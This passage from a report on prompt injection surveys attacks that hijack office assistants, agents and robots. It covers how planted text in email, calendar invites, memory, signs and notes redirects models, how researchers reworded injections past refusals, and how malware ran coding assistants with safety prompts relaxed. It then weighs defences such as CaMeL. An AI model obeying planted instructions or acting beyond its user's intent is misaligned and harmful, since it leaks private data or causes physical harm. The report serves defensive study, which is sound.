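7. **Actions on objective:** the assistant does what the attacker wanted, such as leaking data or moving a shutter.

In a conventional break-in, the attacker does reconnaissance before getting in, but in these cases the attacker can do it afterwards, with a planted prompt that tells the model to examine its own context.

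Some planted instructions persist more strongly than others. One in an email or invitation takes effect only when the assistant happens to retrieve that item, whereas one in the assistant's long-term memory enters every later conversation, whatever the user asks about.

Brodt and colleagues identify the same four stages in Slack AI, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak: access, escalation, the weak form of persistence, and the objective. The Gemini invitation also reached a fifth stage, lateral movement, by spreading from the calendar to other agents and apps. ZombieAgent reached five stages too, including the strong form of persistence.

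The other five cases are not in their collection, but the definitions can be applied to them. ShadowLeak and ReLeak reached the same four stages as EchoLeak, because the researchers had to find wording that overcame a refusal in both cases, and the email could wait in the mailbox. The Copilot Studio attack consisted of access, reconnaissance and the objective. SearchLeak needed little more than access and the objective, because it otherwise relied on ordinary software flaws. ChatMate added command and control, with persistence for at least the length of the session.

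Brodt and colleagues list two attacks that gave an outsider continuing control before ChatMate did. In October 2024, Rehberger planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new instructions from a web page he could edit. In January 2026, Varonis's Reprompt attack made the consumer Copilot fetch new prompts from a server. Rubrik called ChatMate the first documented case of "remote prompt execution", but that is true only if the term is limited to attacks in which the attacker converses with the victim's assistant and reads its answers.

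The kill chain explains the shutter incident better than the trifecta does, because it has a stage for the step from the calendar agent to the home agent and includes physical effects among the possible objectives. The two accounts are compatible, since Brodt and colleagues use Willison's three abilities as the conditions for data theft in the last stage.

Their stage counts are less reliable than the stages themselves. For EchoLeak, they count Copilot automatically mixing the attacker's email with internal documents as privilege escalation, although this is not the same as overcoming a refusal. For Gemini, they count delayed invocation as privilege escalation, but elsewhere treat it as a way to evade defences during initial access. They don't count command and control for ZombieAgent, even though ChatGPT checked an email from the attacker whenever the user wrote something, which seems to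 meet their definition.

The counts also support a steady growth in sophistication less strongly than Brodt and colleagues suggest. None of the three attacks from 2023 in their collection reached four stages, while seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The average number of stages rose from 2.7 to 3.75 and then to 3.95, so most of the rise came in one year, and the 2023 average is based on only three attacks. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and researchers probably get more attention for attacks with many steps.

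Attacks with more stages are not necessarily more harmful. The Copilot Studio attack reached only three stages, yet it delivered customer records without any action by an employee. A long chain may even be a sign that a product was well defended, since attackers add steps to get around obstacles.

### What criminals and states have done

Matsuoka's evidence scale helps sort the reports of real attacks. All ten cases in the table are at level B, which covers weaknesses observed in real products. Level A covers controlled experiments, level C covers confirmed malicious use or a real compromise through the mechanism in question, and level D covers claims without any technical observation.

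The clearest real-world use of planted instructions is still marketing through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in links that opened an assistant with the request already filled in. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons was promoted as a way to get cited more often by AI. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

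Criminals have at least begun to attempt these attacks. The phishing email that Barracuda analysed in October 2026 had the same mailbox as sender and recipient and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. Infosecurity Magazine reports another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice with a hidden instruction for the assistant to include in its summary an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. This attack would not need access to private data or a way to send data out, because the employee would send the money. Barracuda did not report that any assistant had followed the instructions or that anyone had paid.

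The attempts on public web pages were cruder. Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion pages and found only a few injections aimed at stealing data, at least one of which was plainly a website owner's experiment. Other injections told an AI agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the initial number could have been very small.

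The security firm Forcepoint ran a similar search and found the same wording on several unrelated sites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint took this as a sign of organised tools, though neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

The one well-documented case of hijacked assistants with real victims involved malware rather than planted text. In August 2025, attackers distributed poisoned copies of Nx, a tool for programmers. The malware looked for AI coding assistants installed on the victim's computer, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and ran them with their safety prompts relaxed to search for passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports 225 victims, about 2,000 stolen secrets and about 20,000 stolen files. The assistants carried out an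 outsider's instructions using their users' access permissions, but the attackers were already running code on those computers and used the assistants mainly to search them faster.

Brodt and colleagues count a different case as the first real financial loss. In November 2024, somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. This happened in a public contest with the money as its prize, and the winner wrote to the agent directly, so the case is of little help in judging the risk to office workers.

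The 2026 threat reports describe states mainly as users of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws partly on investigations of break-ins, describes North Korean and Chinese groups using models to look for software flaws. When attackers targeted AI systems themselves, they usually tampered with the software around the model. In March 2026, for example, a criminal group compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, and stole cloud credentials. The report describes no case in which planted text took over an office or home assistant.

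Microsoft's annual threat report (Microsoft, 2026) is less specific. It lists AI systems among attackers' current targets and says attackers can exploit them to run commands or steal data, but its main findings don't include a count of hijacked assistants. Public evidence from governments is even more limited. The entry on EchoLeak from the US agency CISA covers a single flaw in the first days after it was publicized.

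### Rare, or hard to detect?

No victim of any of the ten attacks is publicly known. Either few people have used such attacks, or victims and vendors have not noticed them.

The attacks have probably been rare. A thief who plants an email has to wait for a user to ask the right question and can't be sure the model will obey. Older methods are more dependable. According to Help Net Security, 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated in the year to June 2026 began with phishing, and 24% with flaws in public-facing applications. Google also searched public web pages and did not find the copies of published attacks that would be expected if criminals wanted to use planted text widely, though private mail might still hold some.

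But most of these attacks leave the victim little to notice. EchoLeak's victim would have seen a broken image at most, and the data ShadowLeak extracted never crossed the company's network. A firm that later learned a competitor had its figures would probably suspect an employee or a stolen password. According to Microsoft (2026), its Defender email filter began to detect and quarantine prompt injections for some business customers in July 2026. Before then, planted emails were also more likely to go unrecorded.

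Some arithmetic shows how much the silence proves. If n attacks succeed and each independently has a chance d of becoming public, the chance that none does is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If ten attacks succeeded and each had a 10% chance of exposure, the probability that all of them stayed secret would be about 35%. With 500 successful attacks and a 0.2% chance for each, it would be about 37%, so the absence of known victims barely helps to distinguish between these two hypothetical cases. But if each of the 500 had even a 2% chance of exposure, the probability would fall to about 1 in 24,000. Many thefts could therefore have stayed secret only if each was almost impossible to discover.

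Thefts in a mass campaign would be harder to keep secret because discovering one could expose the others. Once one company had found the planted email, its vendor could search other customers' mail for the same text. A mass campaign against office assistants before late 2026 is therefore unlikely. The public evidence can't rule out a spy who sent one carefully worded email to each of a dozen targets, and such a spy could well have succeeded unnoticed.

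Household attacks differ a little because someone at home may see the shutters go up. But most people would blame a faulty switch or another family member before suspecting a calendar invitation.

The marketing prompts were in links sent through ordinary email, and they went unnoticed until Microsoft searched links to AI assistants for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". Microsoft has since published searches that let its customers check up to 30 days of their own records in the same way. A carefully worded attempt to steal data would be harder to find this way, because the wording that got past Copilot's filter in EchoLeak and ReLeak looked like ordinary office mail.

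## Which defences would have stopped these attacks

Each of the ten attacks had to get past the model, any approval the assistant needed from a person, and the limits on what the assistant could reach and where it could send data. Developers can strengthen any of these, or redesign the assistant so that outside text never determines its actions. Nobody has rerun all ten attacks against each kind of defence, so judgements about whether a defence would have stopped a given attack are mostly inferred from the steps that researchers published. In a few cases, the vendor's fix provides a test.

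### Training the model and filtering what it reads

A developer can train a model to ignore planted instructions by showing it many that worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company finds such instructions for the agent in its Atlas browser. A second model, the attacker, drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of what the agent would have done, including reasoning that OpenAI does not show to users. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI trained the attacker on the successes and failures of these attempts, then trained the agent to resist the attacks the attacker found.

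In one of them, a planted email contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside researchers had reported.

A filter works separately from the model and tries to catch injections before they do harm. Anthropic tested such safeguards on its Claude Opus 4.5 model operating a browser, using an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of its attacks without these safeguards, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards, and 1.4% with its improved ones.

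Training and filters could have stopped most of the ten attacks on a given day, but they could not have stopped any of them reliably. ChatGPT's Deep Research refused Radware's early attempts, and Copilot refused Cato's direct order, but both teams kept rewording their instructions until the attack worked. EchoLeak had already got past Microsoft's classifier. In two cases these defences had little sign of an attack to detect, because SearchLeak's instructions reached Copilot as the user's own search, and the Copilot Studio agent's job was to act on strangers' emails.

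David C advises particular caution about filters that search for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also tells buyers to be wary of any product said to stop prompt injection.

Tests often overstate how well defences work, because many replay a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker changes an attack that has failed. Willison's website series *Prompt injection* (2025) covered research in which adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar weakness in defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

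A defence's results can also change with the tasks used to test it. AgentDojo, a widely used test, gives an agent office chores such as handling mail and appointments, and plants instructions in the material the agent reads. Only 1.9% of its attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. The figure rose to 9.0% in *AgentDyn* (2026), a test with less predictable tasks and harder attacks. While under attack, the model completed about 80% of its tasks in AgentDojo and 53.4% in *AgentDyn*.

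Training and filters remain popular because they interfere little with ordinary use. Users notice them mainly when a filter removes a genuine email or the model refuses a legitimate request.

### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on how often injections succeed against its models. The table combines figures from its system cards (the reports it issues with new models) with results for two competitors. Gray Swan is an outside security firm.

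| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
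| | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.5% |
| | | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% |
| | | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, which also reported the coding results for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the rest from the Opus 5 system card. Gray Swan may have changed its attacks between 2025 and 2026, so better models may not explain the whole fall from 4.7% to 0.2%. The coding results show how much the attack matters. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in a restricted coding environment, but a few months later an adaptive attacker got through to its successor on 7% of first tries.

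The most encouraging result came from browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.3%, attacks would fail in all 129 scenarios about one time in twenty.

A low rate per attempt gives less protection when the attacker can try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

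1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Opus 5, with p = 0.002, this gives 3.0% for 15 attempts, 18% for 100 and 63% for 500.

The measured rate for 15 attempts was 2.0%, so the formula's estimate was slightly too high, though rounding may explain part of the difference. From a 4.7% success rate for one attempt on Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the attackers reached only 33.6% and 63%. The attempts were evidently not independent, probably because a model resists some attacks in nearly every wording, so more tries at those add little. The formula's estimate of 63% for 500 attempts on Opus 5 is therefore likely to be too high.

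An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. If 1,000 assistants each had a 0.2% chance of obeying an email, the attacker would hijack two of them on average. But when identical emails go to identical assistants, the outcomes are not independent either. Most wordings would probably fail almost everywhere, while a few would work on many victims at once.

These rates do not apply directly to Copilot or Gemini, whose makers put their own software around the model. The rates still suggest that a company can reduce its risk considerably by choosing a different model, since attacks succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5 with the same number of attempts.

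### Asking the user first

When an action such as sending an email requires confirmation, the assistant prepares it and ordinary software holds it until the user approves, so even a fully hijacked model cannot complete the action alone.

Asking the user for confirmation would have interrupted the attack on the shutters in Tel Aviv, and Google added this step afterwards. It could also have stopped ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent if ChatGPT had asked before opening each web address, though a research agent that asked about every page would be tiresome to use. It would probably not have stopped EchoLeak, ForcedLeak or the image version of ReLeak, because few designers would require approval to display an image.

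Approval protects people only if they can see what they are approving. The victim of the Slack AI attack approved the last step by clicking what looked like a link to log in again. Gemini had the same weakness, which Or Yair exploited by hiding the real question in a language the user did not speak.

Frequent approval requests also wear people down. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that users who constantly have to approve requests may start approving everything. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Suppose Ana's assistant asks for her approval 20 times a working day, and one request a year comes from an attacker. Over 250 working days she sees 5,000 requests and should approve 4,999 of them.

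OpenAI advises users to check each confirmation and to give narrow instructions, since planted text can more easily misdirect an assistant told to go through the mail and do whatever is needed. This is sensible, but it takes some of the attention that the assistant was meant to save. Confirmations therefore suit rare actions with serious consequences. The customer service agent that Zenity copied answered mail within seconds, and it would lose much of its value if an employee had to approve every reply.

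### Fewer permissions and fewer routes out

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, gives a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there. Office assistants usually have far more access than their current task requires. Copilot does not need access to the quarterly figures to answer an employee's question about parental leave.

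David C recommends a stricter version that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, Zenity's agent could not have read other customers' records, because the stranger emailing it was not allowed to read them. Slack AI could not have combined the attacker's public post with the developer's private note, and Gemini could not have raised the shutters after reading the invitation.

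The rule would also prevent a lot of useful work. Ana's assistant could not use her files to answer a supplier's question, because the supplier has no right to open them. According to The Record, the person who proposed the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

A less drastic defence is to let the assistant read private files and strangers' messages together but restrict where it can send anything. All ten cases included a leak, so blocking every route out would have prevented the theft in each of them. In practice, Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI each closed one route and missed another. A complete block would rule out outside images and links, as well as any code or generated files that could contact another server. It would not have prevented the boiler incident or the false medical diagnosis.

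Users can remove some of an agent's access themselves. OpenAI recommends running the Atlas agent in logged-out mode, without access to the user's accounts, whenever the task allows it. This works well for comparing printer prices, but answering email requires the user's account.

David C also advises companies to log what the model reads, writes and does. Attackers usually have to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. ShadowLeak and ReLeak did take many tries, but the researchers made them on accounts they controlled. Criminals could rehearse the same way, and only the vendor would have a chance of noticing.

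### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these limits into a rule for designers. It lists three properties of an agent:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta argues that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. If a task needs all three, the agent should act only with supervision, such as a person's approval.

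Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads mail from untrusted senders, has access to private data and can send email. A spam message could make it forward the user's inbox to an attacker. To guard against this, the designer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, give it no real private data, let it write only to trusted recipients, or require a person to check each draft.

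Willison's lethal trifecta helped inspire the rule, but property C is broader than his third condition because it includes changing something as well as sending data out. The rule therefore covers the shutters, if the designer counts a home's devices as a sensitive system. It would also have covered delayed invocation, because it applies to the whole session, including the later "thanks".

All ten assistants had the three properties, but their designers might not have realised it. EchoLeak used no tool for sending messages. Someone listing Copilot's functions might have concluded that it could read strangers' mail and private files but only display its answers. Aim's researchers discovered that it could communicate externally through an image in an answer. Designers could also overlook memory, where ZombieAgent stored instructions that carried an outsider's text into new sessions that appeared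 clean.

The rule lets an agent search the web first and gain access to internal systems later in the same session, provided that it loses the ability to communicate at that point. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as an agent working in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that the rule does not prevent false answers and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

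### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text from choosing actions. It extends a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose the printers have emailed Ana about a visit, and she tells her assistant: "Put the visit from the printers' last email in my calendar and invite Ben. His address is in the email." CaMeL would handle this in four steps.

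1. The privileged model receives Ana's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, roughly like this:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="printers")
visit = quarantined_model("Find the time and Ben's address", email)
create_event(time=visit.time, invite=visit.address)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags to it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that these tags, called capabilities, record where a piece of data came from and who may read it.
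3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a time and an address. The interpreter stores both and notes that they came from the email.
4. Before it creates the event, the interpreter checks a security policy, which is a rule that somebody wrote in advance. Ana's company might allow invitations to addresses in its own directory and require her approval for any other. Ben is in the directory, so the invitation goes out.

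Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to delete tomorrow's appointments. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but that model has no tools. The privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email, and the program has no step that deletes anything.

The hidden text could instead make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Ben's. The program would continue unchanged, and Willison's original design would send the invitation to the attacker. In CaMeL, the interpreter detects that the address came from an outside email and is not in the directory, so it prompts Ana to confirm it. A false time for the visit would probably get through, because few people would write a policy against taking a meeting's time from an email.

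### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Researchers agree that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but their reports differ on how many ordinary tasks it can still complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminated almost all injections on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of the published CaMeL software on the same test. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing design that let through very few attacks, completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks.

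These later figures come from developers of rival systems, who had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. The choice of model also matters, because the privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data. *CapLite* (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 small models. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the paper's figures imply that CaMeL completed about 27% of tasks while under attack. It also used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, more than three times as many as an undefended agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that agents completed fewer tasks with their extension of CaMeL, but that this loss tended to shrink as models became more capable.

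Some tasks would be difficult even with an excellent planner. If Ana asks her assistant to do everything on a list a colleague emailed, the steps are in the email, which the planner is not allowed to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a basic limit of the two-model approach. It adds that policies are hard to write for agents that operate a screen, because a click has no fixed meaning. A policy can forbid emails to unknown addresses, but a click might open a menu or send money.

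Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, worries about requiring this of ordinary users. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program calls a tool, so the interpreter can stop a long task after most of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it runs and sends it back for repair if it is faulty.

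Newer designs have reduced some of these drawbacks. CapLite let no attacks through in its own tests and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens. With one openly available model, an agent using Kairos completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87.0% without any defence. On open-ended tasks under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent.

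### CaMeL and the ten cases

CaMeL would probably have stopped the attack on the shutters. When Ana asks about her week, the program reads her events and displays them, and when she says "thanks", there is nothing to plan. This holds only if the planner's input excludes the earlier answer, which contains the planted title. Otherwise the title would reach the planner one turn later, as it did in Gemini.

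It is less clear whether CaMeL would have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot answered a question using both the attacker's email and private documents, so CaMeL's quarantined model might have read them together and written an image address containing the private data. To block this, CaMeL would have needed a policy that stopped the interpreter from displaying outside images in text that came partly from a stranger. Blocking ForcedLeak would have required the same policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulation of the output as one of three gaps in CaMeL's protection.

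Another gap is that CaMeL trusts the initial request. In the SearchLeak attack, that request came from the attacker's link, so the planner would have written a program to carry it out. A policy on where private mail may go might still have blocked the leak. The Copilot Studio agent has the same problem because it takes requests from anyone who emails it, but its owner could have set a policy that only the customer concerned may read a record.

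The third gap is side channels, which leak data indirectly, for example through the time a task takes. ZombieAgent used a fixed address for each letter, which shows that an attacker may need only a very simple channel to extract data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a further weakness in systems built like Gemini, where an orchestrator delegates to specialised agents. They set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection but no additional policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator handled it safely as data, but the orchestrator then included the summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

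They call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. The planted title in the Tel Aviv attack also became more dangerous when the calendar agent passed it to the orchestrator. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Their successful attack shows that an attacker who targets the handover can still get past separate protection for each agent.

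### Whether anyone can solve the problem

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C had reached much the same conclusion for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre two weeks earlier. The lower attack success rates of 2026 have not refuted this view, since attacks on even Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2% of cases. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is not secure enough, because an attacker will look for the 1% it misses.

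Developers who favour secure design accept that models will sometimes obey planted text, and try to limit the harm when they do. A program with no step for deleting appointments will not delete any, however persuasive the email. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen whose developers claimed strong guarantees, and he welcomed that it did not rely on adding more AI. Debenedetti and colleagues asked in their paper whether prompt injection was now solved and answered "no", citing the burden of policies and approvals.

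David C is closer to this position than his pessimism suggests. He wants developers to concentrate on safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and he recommends the CaMeL paper. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that takes the same approach. They propose agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, and think the protection is worth the loss of usefulness.

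OpenAI relies more heavily on the model. It thinks firm guarantees are hard to achieve, and hopes to use its computing power and its access to the agent's private reasoning to find attacks before outsiders do. It wants people to be able to trust the agent as they would a careful, security-aware colleague. This approach preserves the most usefulness, and the recent success rates suggest that training is working. But wording that fools one copy of the model may fool every copy, whereas other employees may still spot a scam that fooled a colleague.

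David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, in which attackers smuggle commands into a database. These attacks peaked around 2010, more than ten years after their discovery, because most websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Safer defaults spread only after years of breaches. Developers had a complete fix for SQL injection, but there is none for language models, so he advises that a model may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The customer service agent that Zenity copied is such a system, because a single successful email could expose other customers' records. The risk would be tolerable for an assistant that only drafts replies from published product manuals.

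## Language models that operate vehicles, robots and industrial equipment

The attack in Tel Aviv raised shutters and heated water, both of which a homeowner can quickly reverse. Engineers are also connecting language models to drones, cars and robot arms, where a hijacked model could injure someone. Researchers have tried to hijack the models in such machines with signs, paper notes and spoken phrases, though mostly in simulators or on photographs.

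Physical harm, such as an injury from a collision, can be impossible to reverse, whereas a developer can replace a stolen key. It can also affect people who never chose to use the machine, such as pedestrians. Data leaks affect outsiders too. ForcedLeak exposed the addresses of people who had only filled in a sales form, but none of them was in danger of injury.

Patches also help less with physical systems than with office assistants. Vendors fixed the flaws behind most of the attacks on office assistants by updating their own servers, which protected every customer at once. A robot that runs its software on board may stay vulnerable until somebody updates it, and the update can't undo any damage the robot has already done. A company might have to take its fleet of vehicles off the road while it waits for a fix, and fixes took months in several of the office and household cases.

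Attackers can also reach these machines more directly. Gemini read the planted invitation only when its user asked about the calendar, but a robot's camera picks up whatever is in front of it. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) warns that an attacker can attack through any of a robot's sensors.

### Signs that redirected drones and cars

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sign in the camera's view could redirect a machine that relies on a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a small open model. In each test, the model received camera images and wrote a decision, such as "stop", for ordinary control software to carry out.

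Holding up a sign often failed to change a model's decision. With pedestrians on a crossing, GPT-4o correctly kept a car stationary despite a sign telling it to proceed. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but not its wording, the model decided to drive on.

They therefore automated the search for a good sign. Another language model proposed short phrases, received a report on which ones had worked, and proposed more. An optimiser then tried combinations of phrase and colours, kept the most successful, and sampled more combinations like them. It was looking for the sign π that maximises

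Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ],

where f is the model, p is its instructions, g(Iᵢ, π) is image i with the sign added, and yᵢ is the decision the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 when the model makes that decision and 0 otherwise.

The sum covers many images because an attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see. When the researchers designed a separate sign for each image of the drone's landing site, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 84% of the time. On new images, those signs worked only 48% of the time, while signs designed for many images at once worked about 71% of the time.

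The table shows how often each model made the decision the attacker wanted. The images in the first three tests were not used to design the sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a particular police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
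| Car decides whether to stop, go or turn | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small real car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small real car, sign beside its path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL picked the crowded roof in more than a fifth of cases when no sign was present, so a drone that relied on it would be unsafe even if nobody attacked it.

The researchers parked another robotic vehicle in the real car's path, so the correct decision was to stop. They printed the signs on paper and varied the lighting and positions. The success rates appear to count the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not actual collisions. The researchers did let a simulated drone fly according to the model's decisions. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when a sign on a debris-covered roof said that roof was safe, it landed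 there in 92% of runs.

In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the car could collide with something if it moved forward, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could pick a language that few passers-by can read.

The attacker in this study knew the machine's standing instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. A company can keep its instructions private, though they may leak. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model to run such tests. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls the work the first academic exploration of this kind of attack on machines that act in the physical world.

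### Paper notes and labels

Burbano and colleagues used a computer to search for signs, but plain notes can also work. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) showed three models photographs of a robot arm's workspace, which held plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked them to plan how to put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note on the table was worded as a basket label, a new sorting rule, a message from someone in authority or a direct contradiction of the order.

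Across 5,670 trials, some of which used a harmless note for comparison, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers judged only the written plans, so the arm never moved.

Giving the models a more detailed order made the notes more effective. Gemini followed the notes in 21.3% of trials when the order was only to put a fruit in the blue basket, and in 41.2% when the order included the whole sorting rule. A model that is applying a rule may be more likely to accept a note worded as a change to that rule.

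The models' reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model had paid no attention to the note, whereas Gemini tended to reject the note explicitly. Burbano and colleagues similarly suspect that their signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL because GPT-4o reads text in images better. A model that is better at reading such text may therefore be easier to attack, unless its developers also train it to recognize which text to ignore.

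Blanking out all text in the photographs stopped every attack, but a robot that does this can't read the label on a medicine bottle.

The wording of an injected instruction matters at least as much as the model's size. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, simulated a small wheeled robot that read labels on objects and passed the text to a language model. The robot was supposed to go to zone A, but three labels were written to send it to zone B. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) followed all three every time, as did a Gemma model with about 4 billion. Two models of intermediate size never followed the bluntest label but always followed the other two.

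Dorzhiev ran each combination 100 times, but the repeated runs added little evidence. He had set the models to choose their most probable answer, so most combinations gave the same result every time. The experiment covered only five models and three sentences, and a fourth sentence could have produced a different ranking.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) gave the planted text directly to the models that planned for a group of robots, without using a camera. Its success rates are therefore an upper limit, since a robot may misread a notice seen through a real camera. In *CHAI*, GPT-4o obeyed printed signs in a real corridor about as often as signs that the researchers had added to images by computer, which suggests that misreading would not protect a robot much.

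### A robot dog and a baby doll

In August 2026, a team called BT6 attacked a real robot at the Black Hat conference, using only the robot's built-in camera and microphone. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that it was a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, controlled by Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models. In one demonstration, the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it scanned a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump on them. In another, phrases spoken nearby made it act more aggressively.

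Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work on a robot people can buy. BT6 also warned that planted text can make a robot ignore, delay or reinterpret its operator's later commands. If the robot dog runs at somebody, it may therefore not obey a command to stop, and the operator would need a switch that bypasses the model.

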